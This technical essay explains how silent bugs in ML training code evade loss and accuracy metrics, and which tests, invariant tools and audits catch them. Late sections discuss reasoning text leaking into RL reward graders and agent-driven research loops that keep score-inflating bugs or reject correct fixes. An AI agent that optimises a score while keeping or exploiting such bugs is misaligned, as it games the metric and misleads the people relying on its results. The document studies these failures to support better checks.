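Suppose a network estimates house prices. It returns its 32 predictions for a batch as a column, but the data loader supplies the 32 true prices as a flat list. When a hand-written loss function subtracts one from the other, PyTorch raises no error. It pairs every prediction with every price and returns 1,024 differences instead of 32. The average of their squares works out to

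(average squared gap between the predictions and the mean price) + (variance of the prices)

The network can't change the second term, and it minimizes the first by predicting the mean price for every house. If prices average $300,000 with a standard deviation of $50,000, a network that starts by predicting zero has a loss of 92,500 (with prices in thousands of dollars). The loss then falls by 97%, to about 2,500, but the network has learned only the mean price.

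Gwardys examined nine silent bugs from an earlier collection. One was an accuracy calculation with mismatched shapes, and another was a running loss that the program never reset. Suppose the true loss in five successive epochs is 2.0, 1.0, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, so the model gets worse after the third. A program that averages over all epochs so far displays 2.0, 1.5, 1.27, 1.18 and 1.14, so the model appears to keep improving.

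Reinforcement learning code computes more quantities that can be wrong. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a bug in the TRL library's code for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for language models. The code should have corrected for each token separately, based on the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model generated it. One line used the average ratio over the whole sequence instead, so in a two-token sequence with ratios of 0.5 and 1.5, both tokens would have received 1.0. The loss fell and the model appeared to improve. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with the specification for DeepSeek-V3, and Bajaj argues that nothing measured during training could have exposed it without such an outside reference.

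### Nobody knows what the score should have been

A training run has no known correct result to compare against, so a score of 76% gives no sign that correct code would have reached 77%. Published scores help only a little, because other people's programs differ in data, settings and training time. For example, in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet with 50 seeds. The average accuracy was 75.48%, while the original model had scored 76.1%. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.10 points, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The cause was probably that Picard kept training short to save computing time, but a small bug could have produced the same gap.

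Without a reference, developers can easily settle on the wrong explanation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned large language models to reason in Greek, but accuracy did not improve. The best of 15 versions scored 76.5, against 77.2 for the original model. The researchers blamed the training data for several weeks and built five more datasets to fix it. Eventually they compared three runs that differed only in their seed, which scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Every difference they had been trying to explain was smaller than this 7.7-point spread.

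### Seed noise hides small losses

Suppose a developer trains a buggy version and a corrected version several times each. If the true difference in accuracy is *Δ* and the standard deviation between runs is *σ*, the number of runs needed for each version is about

*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² · *σ*²/*Δ*²

Here *z*₁ is 1.96 for a 5% false alarm rate, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). If the bug lowers the score by 0.2 points and *σ* is 0.3, then *n* = 2 × 2.8² × 0.09/0.04, or about 36 runs of each version. Detecting a drop of 0.1 points would take about 140 runs of each.

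Most developers run each version once. If a bug lowers the average score by 0.2 points and the standard deviation between runs is 0.3, the buggy version scores higher than the corrected one about 32% of the time. Even with three runs of each version, a significance test would detect the difference only about 13% of the time.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explained how to calculate the number of seeds needed to detect a difference between two reinforcement learning algorithms. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured the noise on five tasks, using 200 seeds for each source of randomness. The choice of training and test examples caused the most variance, and the initial weights generally caused less than half as much. The total variation was about as large as the typical improvement from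 one published record to the next. Picard trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, and accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%.

Recent results are mixed on how much a language model's accuracy varies between training runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes up to 410 million weights, and found final accuracy largely stable. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that at 1.3 billion weights, random initialization and data order can move accuracy by 2 to 4 points. Scores can also vary within a single run. In *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), a 1-billion-weight model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a test of science questions, ranged over 1.7 points within the last 30 saved versions.

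Averages over many tests vary less between runs than single test scores. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a pretrained model's average score was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 with three seeds, while its score on BLiMP, a grammar test, varied by 1.6 points. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.1 points for an average over ten tests, but its three runs shared the first 90% of training, so this probably understates the noise between fully separate runs.

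Fine-tuning can be much noisier. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 12.83 over five seeds on COPA, a small test of cause and effect, which is a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. The table applies the formula to a loss of 0.2 points:

| Measurement | Standard deviation between seeds | Runs of each version needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ImageNet (Picard) | 0.10 | 4 |
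| Training on CIFAR-10 (Picard) | 0.23 | 21 |
| Pretraining, average of several tests (*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*) | 0.25 | 25 |
| Fine-tuning, COPA (*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*) | 3.6 | about 5,000 |
| Fine-tuning, Greek reasoning (Kirouane and Petrocheilos) | 4.4 | about 7,600 |

The lower rows depend on standard deviations from three or five runs, which are rough estimates. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that the true standard deviations could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

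Developers can reduce the number of runs by running both versions with the same seeds and comparing each pair. In the pretraining study, the baseline varied by 0.5 points across seeds, but the gain from the method under test was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Pairing might therefore cut the 25 runs in the table to a handful. Pairing helps less if the bug fix changes how the program draws random numbers, because the two versions then no longer share initial weights or batches.

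Someone who rewrites code needs to show that nothing changed. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, point out that finding no significant difference over two or three runs doesn't establish this. The developer has to choose a margin and show that the difference lies inside it. With a margin of 0.2 points and a standard deviation of 0.3, their formula requires about 39 runs of each version, even if the two are identical. When they applied the method to an earlier comparison of their own, they found that its two runs per version gave only about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence, and that an 80% chance would have required 12 runs per version.

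Scoring also adds noise, because language models often choose their answers partly at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) scored nine models with 20 evaluation seeds each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure looks too high, because on AIME'24, a mathematics test with 30 problems, the standard deviation can't exceed about 9 points if a model's answers are independent. The 15 is more likely the gap between the best and worst runs. Still, one more correct answer on that test adds more than 3 points.

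*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes noise caused by randomness in a model's answers from noise caused by the choice of questions. Repeated attempts average out the first kind but not the second, which a longer test reduces. Neither remedy reduces the difference between training seeds, which only more training runs can average out.

### Averages hide local damage

If a bug lowers accuracy from 90% to 60% on 2% of a benchmark's questions, the total score falls by 0.02 × 30, or 0.6 points, which is less than the seed noise in several of these studies. In a test of 1,000 questions, the model would answer 12 of the 20 affected questions correctly instead of 18.

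Someone looking at those 20 questions would notice that drop, but the developer doesn't know in advance which ones to look at. Splitting the test into 50 groups of 20 and checking each at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms on average, even with no bug.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw a collapse of this kind on logic questions with three possible answers (true, false and unknown). Changing only the seed lowered the share of true statements that one model identified from 84.7% to 17.3%, while its results for the other two answers stayed the same. The logic score, an average over the three answers, would fall by about 22 points, and an average over logic and two other subjects would fall by about 7.5. In a benchmark with 50 equally weighted categories, the same collapse in one category would lower the total by only 1.3 points.

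Models with similar scores can also get different questions right. In the runs that van der Wal and colleagues compared, agreement between seeds on individual answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A bug could therefore turn many right answers wrong and as many wrong answers right without changing the total score.

The training loss averages over every kind of text, so it can hide a defect that affects only some abilities. Allen-Zhu notes that Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, often reaches a lower loss early in training because it memorizes quickly, yet does poorly on complex reasoning. A bug that damaged reasoning but not memorization could also leave the loss curve looking good.

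### Tuning adapts to the bug

Developers tune hyperparameters on the code they have, so the chosen values can compensate for its bugs. Suppose a bug doubles every gradient in a network trained with plain SGD, and correct code works best with a learning rate of 0.1. A search will then find 0.05 and reach the same accuracy. If someone later fixes the bug but keeps the learning rate, every step is half the right size and the score drops, so the fix looks like a mistake. Some users who switched from Adam to AdamW had a similar experience.

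Tuning also selects lucky runs. If a developer tries 20 equally good settings and the standard deviation between runs is 0.3 points, the best result will on average be about 0.56 points above the true mean. If a bug in that code lowers the score by 0.2 points, the first run of the corrected code will beat that best result only about one time in seven. Picard warned that researchers may search for a lucky seed without knowing it, just by adjusting their models. With 200 settings, which an automated agent could easily try, the expected gain from luck rises to about 0.8 points.

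A fair comparison would tune both versions separately, but the search also adds noise. Bouthillier and colleagues repeated three kinds of hyperparameter search 20 times each, with up to 200 trials per search, and found that the choice of hyperparameters caused about as much variance on average as the initial weights. Ideally, the whole search would be repeated for every run, but that would take an enormous amount of compute. They found that tuning once and then varying as many of the other random choices as possible came closer to the ideal result, with about one fifty-first of the compute.

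Comparing a new method with a baseline may not expose the bug either, because researchers often build both on the same code to make the comparison fair. If a bug lowers both scores by one point, the difference between them is still correct, and nobody has a reason to look further. If it lowers one score more than the other, the ranking can be wrong, as it was with CBOW and skip-gram.

### Properties that no score covers

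The noise schedule in Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, caused a defect that barely showed in the usual scores. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. In training, the program mixes each picture with random noise at one of 1,000 levels, and the schedule sets the proportions. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps.

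Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, found that even the highest level in training did not consist of pure noise. The input was

0.068 × picture + 0.998 × noise

The remaining trace of the picture is faint but detectable in averages. The basic version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 represents a picture as grids of 64 by 64 numbers. The mean of 4,096 random noise values is typically within about 0.016 of zero. If a grid's mean is 0.5 before noise is added, the trace shifts the noisy grid's mean by 0.034, about twice that typical deviation. The network therefore learned to infer overall brightness from the mean of its input.

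When the program generates a picture, it supplies the network with pure noise whose mean is close to zero, and the network produces a picture of medium brightness. The model failed even on prompts such as "Solid black color". The generation software made this worse because, with 10 steps, the official code for DDIM, a common method, starts at level 901 instead of 1,000, and the network's training inputs at level 901 contained even more of the picture.

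To repair a model that couldn't make a black picture, Lin and colleagues changed the schedule, the training target, the choice of steps and the setting that controls how closely a picture follows its prompt. They trained the changed model for another 50,000 steps and, as a control, did the same with an unchanged copy on the same data. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower when they are more alike. The official model scored 23.76, the control 22.96 and the repaired model 21.66. The fixes therefore improved the score by only 1.3 beyond the 0.8 gained from extra training. The prompts were captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and presumably seldom called for a plain black or white image.

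People had noticed that the pictures were never very dark or very bright, and some worked around it. One method, offset noise, randomly shifts all the noise in a channel during training so the network stops relying on the mean. Lin and colleagues found that this allowed very bright and dark pictures, but they called it a trick that didn't fix the cause and could make pictures too bright or too dark.

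The flaw persisted after it was discovered. *One More Step* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced an add-on that corrects the brightness without changing the model's weights. *SDXL-Lightning* (2024) reports that SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion, still used the flawed schedule. The SDXL-Lightning researchers wanted to generate pictures in very few steps, which made the flaw much more harmful. They worked around it by feeding the network pure noise at the highest noise level during training, as the developers of SDXL-Turbo, another fast version, had done.

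A related error misled researchers who used diffusion models to estimate the distance to objects in a photograph. These models seemed to need many steps, which made them slow. *Fine-Tuning Image-Conditional Diffusion Models is Easier than You Think* (2024) traced the slowness to an unnoticed flaw in the DDIM code. The rule that Lin and colleagues criticized can cause this. With a single step, it selects noise level 1 out of 1,000, so the network receives pure noise labeled as an almost clean picture. The corrected model was more than 200 times faster and performed about as well as the best earlier configuration. The accuracy scores had been correct for each number of steps, but researchers had wrongly concluded that the method itself needed many.

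### When good scores are enough

Large faults show up quickly in metrics. If the standard deviation between runs, *σ*, is 0.3 points, two single runs typically differ by about 0.4 points by chance, so a bug that lowers the score by 5 points is obvious after one run with it and one without. The two runs that van der Wal and colleagues identified as outliers stood out in final accuracy, and both had spikes in the loss. *Ekka* (2026), a study of software that runs trained models, found that 43.8% of the reported silent errors appeared as a drop in overall accuracy, although reports cover only the errors that someone noticed.

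Developers can also reasonably ignore some defects. If a developer tests a photo-sorting model on photographs like those it will receive, a bug that lowers its score by 0.2 points does little harm. Finding the bug could take dozens of training runs, and the same computing time might bring a larger improvement elsewhere. Fixing it might also require retuning everything that depends on the current code.

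This reasoning fails when the score doesn't measure something people want from the model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that fine-tuning barely changed accuracy, but the original model reasoned in Greek on none of 1,000 test questions, while the released models did so on about 98%. A bug that undid the switch to Greek would hardly have moved the accuracy score. Measuring the share of Greek in the reasoning would have caught it in one run, because that share was the same for all three seeds. The reasoning text that leaked into Anthropic's reward code also affected a property that task scores didn't measure.

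Ten bugs that each lower a benchmark score by 0.2 points would together lower it by about 2 points if their effects add. A 2-point drop is easy to detect in a comparison with a correct program, but the developer doesn't have one, and fixing any single bug produces a gain too small to distinguish from noise.

A defect that is harmless in one use can matter in another. The flaw in Stable Diffusion's noise schedule did little visible harm to ordinary pictures generated in many steps. It became a serious problem when developers wanted black backgrounds or pictures generated in only a few steps, and by then other models had inherited it.

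## Which checks find what the metrics miss?

Tests that take far less compute than a training run would have caught most of the bugs in the earlier sections. A model's score is hard to predict, but these tests check for a result that is known in advance, such as a value that follows from arithmetic or agreement between two runs that should match.

### Tests that take minutes

The check on a classifier's first loss described earlier also works for an untrained language model. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the first loss should be near ln(50,257), or about 10.8. A much higher value usually means that the initial weights are too large and the network starts out confident in wrong answers. With four gradient accumulation steps, a value near 2.7 would suggest that the code divides the loss by four one time too many.

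Wrong labels don't change the initial loss. If every token has a probability of 1/50,257, the loss is 10.8 whichever token the code treats as correct, so a program that shifts its labels twice passes the check. The faulty averaging in gradient accumulation passes too, because every small batch has about the same mean loss at the start. When a run starts from a trained model, the initial loss should match that model's own loss on the same text. This comparison exposes a loading error like the one with gpt-oss-20b.

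A network should also be able to memorize a few examples. Karpathy advises training on a single batch of as few as two examples until the loss reaches its lowest possible value. The loss gets stuck at 1.46 in a ten-category network with a second softmax, and at the variance of the prices in the batch in the house-price network. This check misses wrong labels, because a network memorizes them as easily as right ones. It also misses a leak of the next word into the input, which makes the loss fall even faster.

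A gradient check tests the code that computes gradients. The developer computes the loss with one weight raised by a small amount *h* and again with it lowered by *h*, then divides the difference by 2*h*. The result should closely match the gradient from backpropagation. For the loss *w*³ at *w* = 2, the exact gradient is 12, and with *h* = 0.01 the calculation gives (8.120601 − 7.880599)/0.02 = 12.0001. For word2vec's CBOW with five neighbors, the result would have differed from the code's gradient by a factor of five.

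Checking one weight's gradient takes two extra runs of the network, so developers usually check a few dozen weights in a small copy of the model. The check also needs 64-bit numbers. In bf16, the next value above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 has no effect. The check can't find an error in the loss, because both gradients are then computed from the same wrong loss. It also doesn't test the optimizer, so Simon's network would have passed, since its frozen encoder had correct gradients. Comparing the weights before and after one step would have caught that bug.

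Karpathy advises looking at the data in the line of code just before the model receives it, after all the cropping, shuffling and masking. For text, this means turning the tokens back into words and marking the ones that count towards the loss. Reading a few conversations this way would have shown that GLM-5.3-Flash's mask left out the end of each reply. To see repeated augmentations, the developer has to compare batches from different workers and epochs.

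### Runs that should agree

An equivalence test compares two configurations that should give the same result. For example, one batch of 16 texts should give the same update as 16 batches of one text, and a resumed run should match an uninterrupted one. The developer turns off dropout and gives both runs the same initial weights and data, so that chance can't explain a difference.

A test catches a bug only if its data make the bug visible. Faulty accumulation barely changes the loss when the small batches have similar lengths, so a test for it needs batches of very different lengths. Even then, comparing two runs can't expose an error they share, which is why muellerzr's curves agreed although both runs used labels shifted twice.

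Even two correct runs differ slightly, because adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding. Developers therefore often allow a gap of a few percent in the loss. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one that collected the 88 silent errors) reproduced a bug that such a limit catches late. When the software split a model across GPUs, it looked up the wrong vectors for some words. The loss took 4,000 steps, more than six hours, to move 3% away from that of the correct program.

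Their tool, also called TTrace, needs one step. It trains a small version of the model on several GPUs and again on a single GPU, then compares the layers' inputs, outputs and gradients. For two results *A* and *B*, it calculates |*A* − *B*|/|*A*|, the size of the difference relative to the size of *A*.

TTrace measures normal rounding error by running the single-GPU program twice, the second time with inputs changed by about as much as rounding would change them. It uses the difference between the runs to set a separate limit for each layer, because rounding errors accumulate from layer to layer. A bug in one layer also affects the results of every later layer. To find the faulty layer, TTrace can then feed each layer the same fresh input in both programs, which leaves only that layer's results in disagreement.

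TTrace detected 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used framework for training across many GPUs. Adding it took fewer than ten lines of code. But checking a single step can miss errors that appear only under certain conditions, such as BLOOM's clipping bug, which took effect only when the gradient norm was above the limit.

This method suits software that runs trained models, because there is often a slower program for the same model that researchers trust. *Ekka* describes a bug in vLLM, a popular serving program, that applied a limited attention window to every layer of the Gemma 3 model instead of only some. Accuracy on one benchmark fell by nearly 30%, and developers spent months on wrong explanations.

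The tool, also called Ekka, uses a language model to match the parts of the two programs and write code that lines up their outputs. For each part it calculates

(distance from the serving program's output to the full-precision reference) / (distance from the reference's own low-precision output to the full-precision reference)

Correct parts have a ratio near 1, because rounding causes both distances. In the researchers' tests, 99% of correct parts had ratios of about 1.4 or less, while faulty parts had ratios from 3.1 to 1,094. Ekka reports the first part after which the ratio stays high.

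On 17 reproduced bugs, Ekka found the faulty part 80% of the time in one attempt and 88% within five, at about $30 per case. Each attempt could name three suspects. Ekka also diagnosed four open bugs, which the developers of the serving programs confirmed, although one of the four is among the 17. The researchers say the method suits reproducible differences from a reference better than timing errors or failing hardware.

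### Rules that hold in every healthy run

Invariants must hold at every step if the code is correct, so checking them doesn't require a second run. In *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022) wrote invariants by hand. They collected common mistakes from earlier studies and programmers' forums, then worked out which property of normal training each mistake would break. For example, initial weights should be small random numbers on a scale that suits the network's design.

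Their tool, TheDeepChecker, tests these properties before, during and after training. They tried it on programs with inserted faults and on 20 real faulty programs, half from Stack Overflow and half from GitHub. They report that it covered more kinds of bugs than Amazon's SageMaker Debugger, which applies rules to saved logs, and detected unstable training more accurately.

Handwritten rules fall behind when libraries change. Jiang and colleagues therefore built TrainCheck, which they presented at the systems conference OSDI in 2025 and which derives its rules from programs that work. BLOOM's drifting copies show how it does this:

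1. TrainCheck runs healthy examples, such as a library's official tutorials, for up to 100 steps. It records which functions run and how the weights change. Storing all the weights would take too much space, so it keeps a hash of each matrix, a short code calculated from all its numbers.
2. It fills in general templates with what it recorded. One template states that two values are always equal, and another that certain functions always run in a fixed order. One resulting guess is that a weight matrix is the same on every GPU.
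3. It tests each guess against the records. This guess fails 38 times for every success, because most matrices are slices that should differ between GPUs. TrainCheck looks for a feature that separates the successes from the failures, and finds a label that marks some matrices as unsliced. The guess becomes a rule for those matrices only. If no feature separates them, TrainCheck drops the guess.
4. During a real run, it checks each rule wherever its condition applies.

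TrainCheck derived this rule from a run on two GPUs, although BLOOM trained on 384. A difference of 0.00000001 in a single value is enough to break it. In the reproduction, the clipping bug first took effect in the second step, and TrainCheck reported it in the third. A method that kept only rules with a high success rate would have discarded this rule at the third step.

Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 silent errors, 14 new ones and six from their collection of 88. Their tool, TrainCheck, detected 18 of them within one step of the error first taking effect. Alarms based on loss, accuracy and gradient size caught only two, and in both the model had stopped learning.

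TrainCheck missed two errors because it doesn't record the values involved. In one, the Transformers library miscounted the total number of steps under gradient accumulation and stopped training early. The count was an ordinary Python number, which TrainCheck doesn't track. In the other, a function that saves the model to disk corrupted its temporary copy of the weights, while the training itself was correct.

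The researchers also used TrainCheck to trace six bugs from unsolved reports by users of training libraries. In one, a user had created the optimizer before another library prepared the model for several GPUs. That preparation replaced the model's weights, so the optimizer held weights that the network no longer used. These six are weaker evidence that TrainCheck finds *silent* bugs, because the users had already noticed something was wrong. The researchers report that two of the bugs made the program hang and one raised an error.

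TrainCheck's false alarm rate on 63 programs without known bugs was below 2% when it had learned from five or six examples of similar training, and below 5% with two or three. A faulty program can produce many more false alarms. In the optimizer case, 52 of TrainCheck's 100 alarms were correct, and most of the others were easy to dismiss. Some, for instance, were raised because the dropout rate wasn't 0.5, the value used in the example program.

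The researchers derived about 3,000 rules for PyTorch from six example programs and kept the 100 they considered most important. Checking 100 rules usually slowed training by less than 2%. The worst slowdown was 60%, on a toy network whose steps took almost no time. Deriving the rules took up to 38 hours, but this is done before the run.

The rules can also inherit errors from the examples. PyTorch's tutorial used to repeat its random crops, and TrainCheck could have recorded that repetition as normal behavior. Because TrainCheck stores hashes, it can't distinguish a tiny difference from a huge one.

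Large training runs already use simpler checks of the same kind. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of language models, describes hash checks used mainly to find GPUs that calculate wrongly. In one run, the team traced gradient norms of about a million to a single machine. The hash checks also exposed errors in the training code, including some that made copies of a model drift apart, as BLOOM's did.

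### Searching the source code

A static tool reads a program without running it. PYSIASSIST, by Hong and colleagues, turns a script into two graphs, one of the order in which operations can run and one of how data moves between them. It searches the graphs for 12 known mistakes, such as failing to clear the gradients.

The researchers tested it on the same pieces of forum code that they gave to ChatGPT. It found 110 bugs, or 85.3% of the total (its recall), and raised nine false alarms on the 63 correct pieces, so 92.4% of its alarms were correct (its precision). However, the researchers chose only bugs that matched the 12 patterns, and the recurring patterns in their study account for about half of the silent bugs they collected. Across all of those bugs, recall would be closer to 42%.

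Precision would also be lower in ordinary code, where fewer pieces are faulty. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 pieces contain one of these mistakes. At the same rates, the tool would find about 43 of them and raise roughly 136 false alarms, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the correct pieces in the test were mostly repaired versions of faulty code, which are probably harder to tell from faulty code than ordinary correct code is.

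A narrower rule, Trail of Bits' *numpy-in-pytorch-datasets* for the code scanner Semgrep, warns about NumPy random numbers in a PyTorch dataset. It matches only the function `randint`, and only inside the method that loads an example. It therefore misses datasets that generate noise with another NumPy function, as well as PyTorch's old tutorial, which made its random crops in a separate class. The rule also doesn't check the PyTorch version, so since version 1.9 many of its warnings have been about code that works correctly.

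### Audits of what the reward code reads

Anthropic's reward code had access to reasoning text that it should never have received, and none of the tests so far examines that. The simplest audit is to read a random sample of the exact inputs. If a fraction *p* of the inputs is faulty, the chance that *n* random inputs include at least one faulty one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

As the earlier figures for Anthropic's two faults showed, reading 100 random inputs is more than enough to find a common fault but will probably miss a rare one. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects a fraction *p* of inputs, an auditor has to read roughly 3/*p* of them. An auditor who reads 100 inputs and finds nothing can conclude only that the fault rate is probably below 3%, which could still mean almost 30,000 faulty episodes in a run of a million.

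Choosing which inputs to read helps more than reading more of them. Claude Opus 4.6's smaller fault was concentrated near the end of training, a stage that Redwood Research suggested auditing more closely. If 0.01% of all inputs were faulty and all of those were in the last 1% of the run, 1% of the inputs there would be faulty, and reading 300 inputs from that part would give a 95% chance of finding one. An audit spread evenly over the run would need 30,000 inputs for the same chance.

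An automatic audit alters something that the reward code should ignore and checks whether the score changes. The auditor takes a finished episode, replaces only the reasoning text and scores it again. A language-model grader may give the same episode different scores, so the auditor also rescores unchanged episodes to measure this variation. Suppose repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and replacing the reasoning shifts them by 0.1 points on average. By the formula for comparing training runs, detecting the shift takes about 390 episodes. Each episode needs only two scores, so the audit takes far less compute than a training run.

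Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports a similar fault at OpenAI, where the language models that graded the work could read the chain of thought in some training of recent models. OpenAI discovered this when it built an automatic detector and scanned earlier runs with it.

The same method works on the model. Changing the last word of a text should not change the predictions for earlier words. If it does, information is leaking from later words. Replacing the other photographs in a batch should also not affect a prediction at test time, but in GCViT it did.

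### The intention behind each check

Someone has to state what the program should do before any of these checks can find a bug. An equivalence test needs someone who knows which two runs should agree, and TrainCheck needs someone to choose working examples. An audit needs someone who knows what doesn't belong in the reward inputs.

None of the checks alone would have exposed the flaw in Adam's weight decay. The first loss was normal, and networks could memorize a batch. A gradient check would have passed, because *λw* is the correct gradient of the penalty. Comparing two libraries would have shown no difference, because both used the same formula, and TrainCheck would have derived its rules from examples that also used that formula.

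Weight decay should shrink every weight by the same fraction, which is easy to test once someone writes it down. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 0.01, one step with no gradient from the data should remove 0.001% of each weight. Adam with an L2 penalty instead moves every weight by about 0.001 on its first step, so a weight of 1 loses 0.1% and a weight of 0.1 loses 1%. Doubling the strength changes almost nothing. The test takes a minute, but people who thought weight decay and an L2 penalty were equivalent had no reason to run it.

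For each case, the table lists a check that would probably have caught the bug and the statement that the check depends on. Most of these pairings are inferences from how the bugs worked, but TrainCheck did catch reproductions of BLOOM's bug and of the bug where data-loading workers shared a seed.

| Case | Check | What someone must state first |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay in Adam | One step with no gradient from the data | Every weight shrinks by the same fraction |
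| Gradient accumulation | One full batch against small batches of very uneven length | Splitting a batch doesn't change the update |
| Repeated augmentations | Comparing random numbers across workers and epochs; TrainCheck | Workers and epochs use different random numbers |
| OpenAI's reversed reward | Reading samples during the run; scoring one cheerful and one explicit text | Cheerful text earns the higher reward |
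| BLOOM's drifting copies | Comparing hashes across GPUs; TrainCheck | Unsliced weights are identical on all GPUs |
| BloombergGPT's scale factors | Printing the list of weights that the optimizer decays | Scale factors are exempt from decay |
| GPT-4.5's `torch.sum` fault | Running a second summing routine on the same numbers | Both routines give the same total, apart from rounding |
| Reasoning text in Anthropic's reward code | Reading 100 random inputs; replacing the reasoning and scoring again | Reasoning text doesn't affect the reward |
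| CBOW's missing factor | Gradient check | The update follows the gradient of the stated loss |
| Simon's frozen encoder | Comparing weights before and after one step | Every layer in training changes |
| Stable Diffusion's noise schedule | Calculating the picture's share of the input at the highest noise level | The highest level is pure noise |

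## Does automated, metric-driven research remove silent bugs or build on them?

Every check in the previous section starts with a statement of what the code should do. Automated research often starts with only one such statement, that a score should improve. An agent, meaning a language model that can edit files and run programs, changes the training code, trains a model and compares its score with the best so far. If the score is better, the agent keeps the change and builds on it; otherwise it restores the old code and tries something else.

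An automated, metric-driven loop removes a bug if doing so improves the score. It gets no signal to fix a bug that doesn't affect the score, and it will keep one that inflates it. A bug that the loop has already tuned around is harder to remove, because a correct fix can make the score worse.

### How a loop can reject a correct fix

Suppose a stray factor of 0.5 in the schedule code halves the learning rate. The network learns best at a rate of 0.1, where its validation loss is 2.00, and the loss is 0.05 higher at half or twice that rate. The developer has set the rate to 0.1, so the network trains at 0.05. The table shows what happens when an agent starts from this code and keeps only changes that lower the loss:

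| What the agent tries | Rate in the settings | Stray factor | Actual rate | Validation loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.1 | Present | 0.05 | 2.05 | Starting point |
| Double the rate | 0.2 | Present | 0.1 | 2.00 | Keep |
| Double it again | 0.4 | Present | 0.2 | 2.05 | Reject |
| Delete the stray factor | 0.2 | Gone | 0.2 | 2.05 | Reject |
| Delete the factor and halve the rate | 0.1 | Gone | 0.1 | 2.00 | Reject, because it only ties |

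If the agent had deleted the stray factor first, the loss would have fallen from 2.05 to 2.00 and the loop would have kept the correct code. Changing the learning rate brings the same gain, so whether the bug stays depends on which change the agent tries first. The agent may well start with the learning rate, because that means editing one number, whereas finding the stray factor means reading the schedule code.

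In this example, the bug no longer costs anything once the agent has doubled the rate. It does cost something if the new rate can offset only part of the bug. Suppose that the stray factor affects only some layers and that the loss is

2.00 + 0.08 × (0.75*a*² + 0.25*b*²)

where *a* is the number of doublings between the affected layers' rate and the best rate, and *b* is the same for the other layers. The agent will settle on a rate of about 0.17, with a loss of 2.015. Deleting the stray factor at that rate raises the loss to 2.045, so the loop rejects the fix. Deleting the factor and also returning the rate to 0.1 would lower the loss to 2.000, but the agent would have to make both edits in one attempt.

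An automated research loop gets stuck with a bug if it first changes a setting in a way that offsets the bug, then finds the bug and tests the fix against the best version so far without readjusting that setting. Developers who tune by hand face the same problem, but an agent can try many more settings and so offset a bug more completely.

Random variation causes further mistakes. In the earlier example of a bug that lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, the buggy version scored higher than the corrected one about 32% of the time. For bugs of this size, a loop that compares one run of each version would therefore reject about a third of correct fixes and accept about a third of the new bugs the agent introduces.

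One option is to retune the affected settings before judging a fix, which takes several extra runs. Another is to accept a correction that leaves the score unchanged. The option that needs the least compute is an invariant check that doesn't use the score, such as printing the learning rate the optimizer applies and comparing it with the one in the settings.

A reviewer can also veto a result that improves the score. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta in *Aligning Autoresearch*, though not on training code. An agent wrote benchmark tasks for other agents and revised them to be harder, so a lower score was better. A language model judged each version on criteria such as correctness and feasibility. In one run, the fifth version had the lowest score so far, 47.4, but the judge found the tasks infeasible, and the loop went back to the third version. The eighth version passed every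 criterion and scored 43.5, so in this run the veto didn't prevent a better score.

### A missing multiplier in nanochat

The best-known case of such a loop repairing training code comes from Karpathy, whose 2019 post described how training code can fail silently. In March 2026 he reported results from using his program autoresearch to run the loop on nanochat, his small open-source project for training a chat model. Nanochat's documentation includes a leaderboard of training times for a model that matches GPT-2 on a benchmark score called CORE. The training time was 3.04 hours in late January and 2.91 hours in early February.

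According to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026), agents worked on the code for two days and found about 20 improvements, which together cut nanochat's leaderboard time by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. One improvement added a missing scale factor to attention, the operation that determines how much weight a language model gives each earlier token. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) also lists this change and explains that attention had been spread too widely across tokens.

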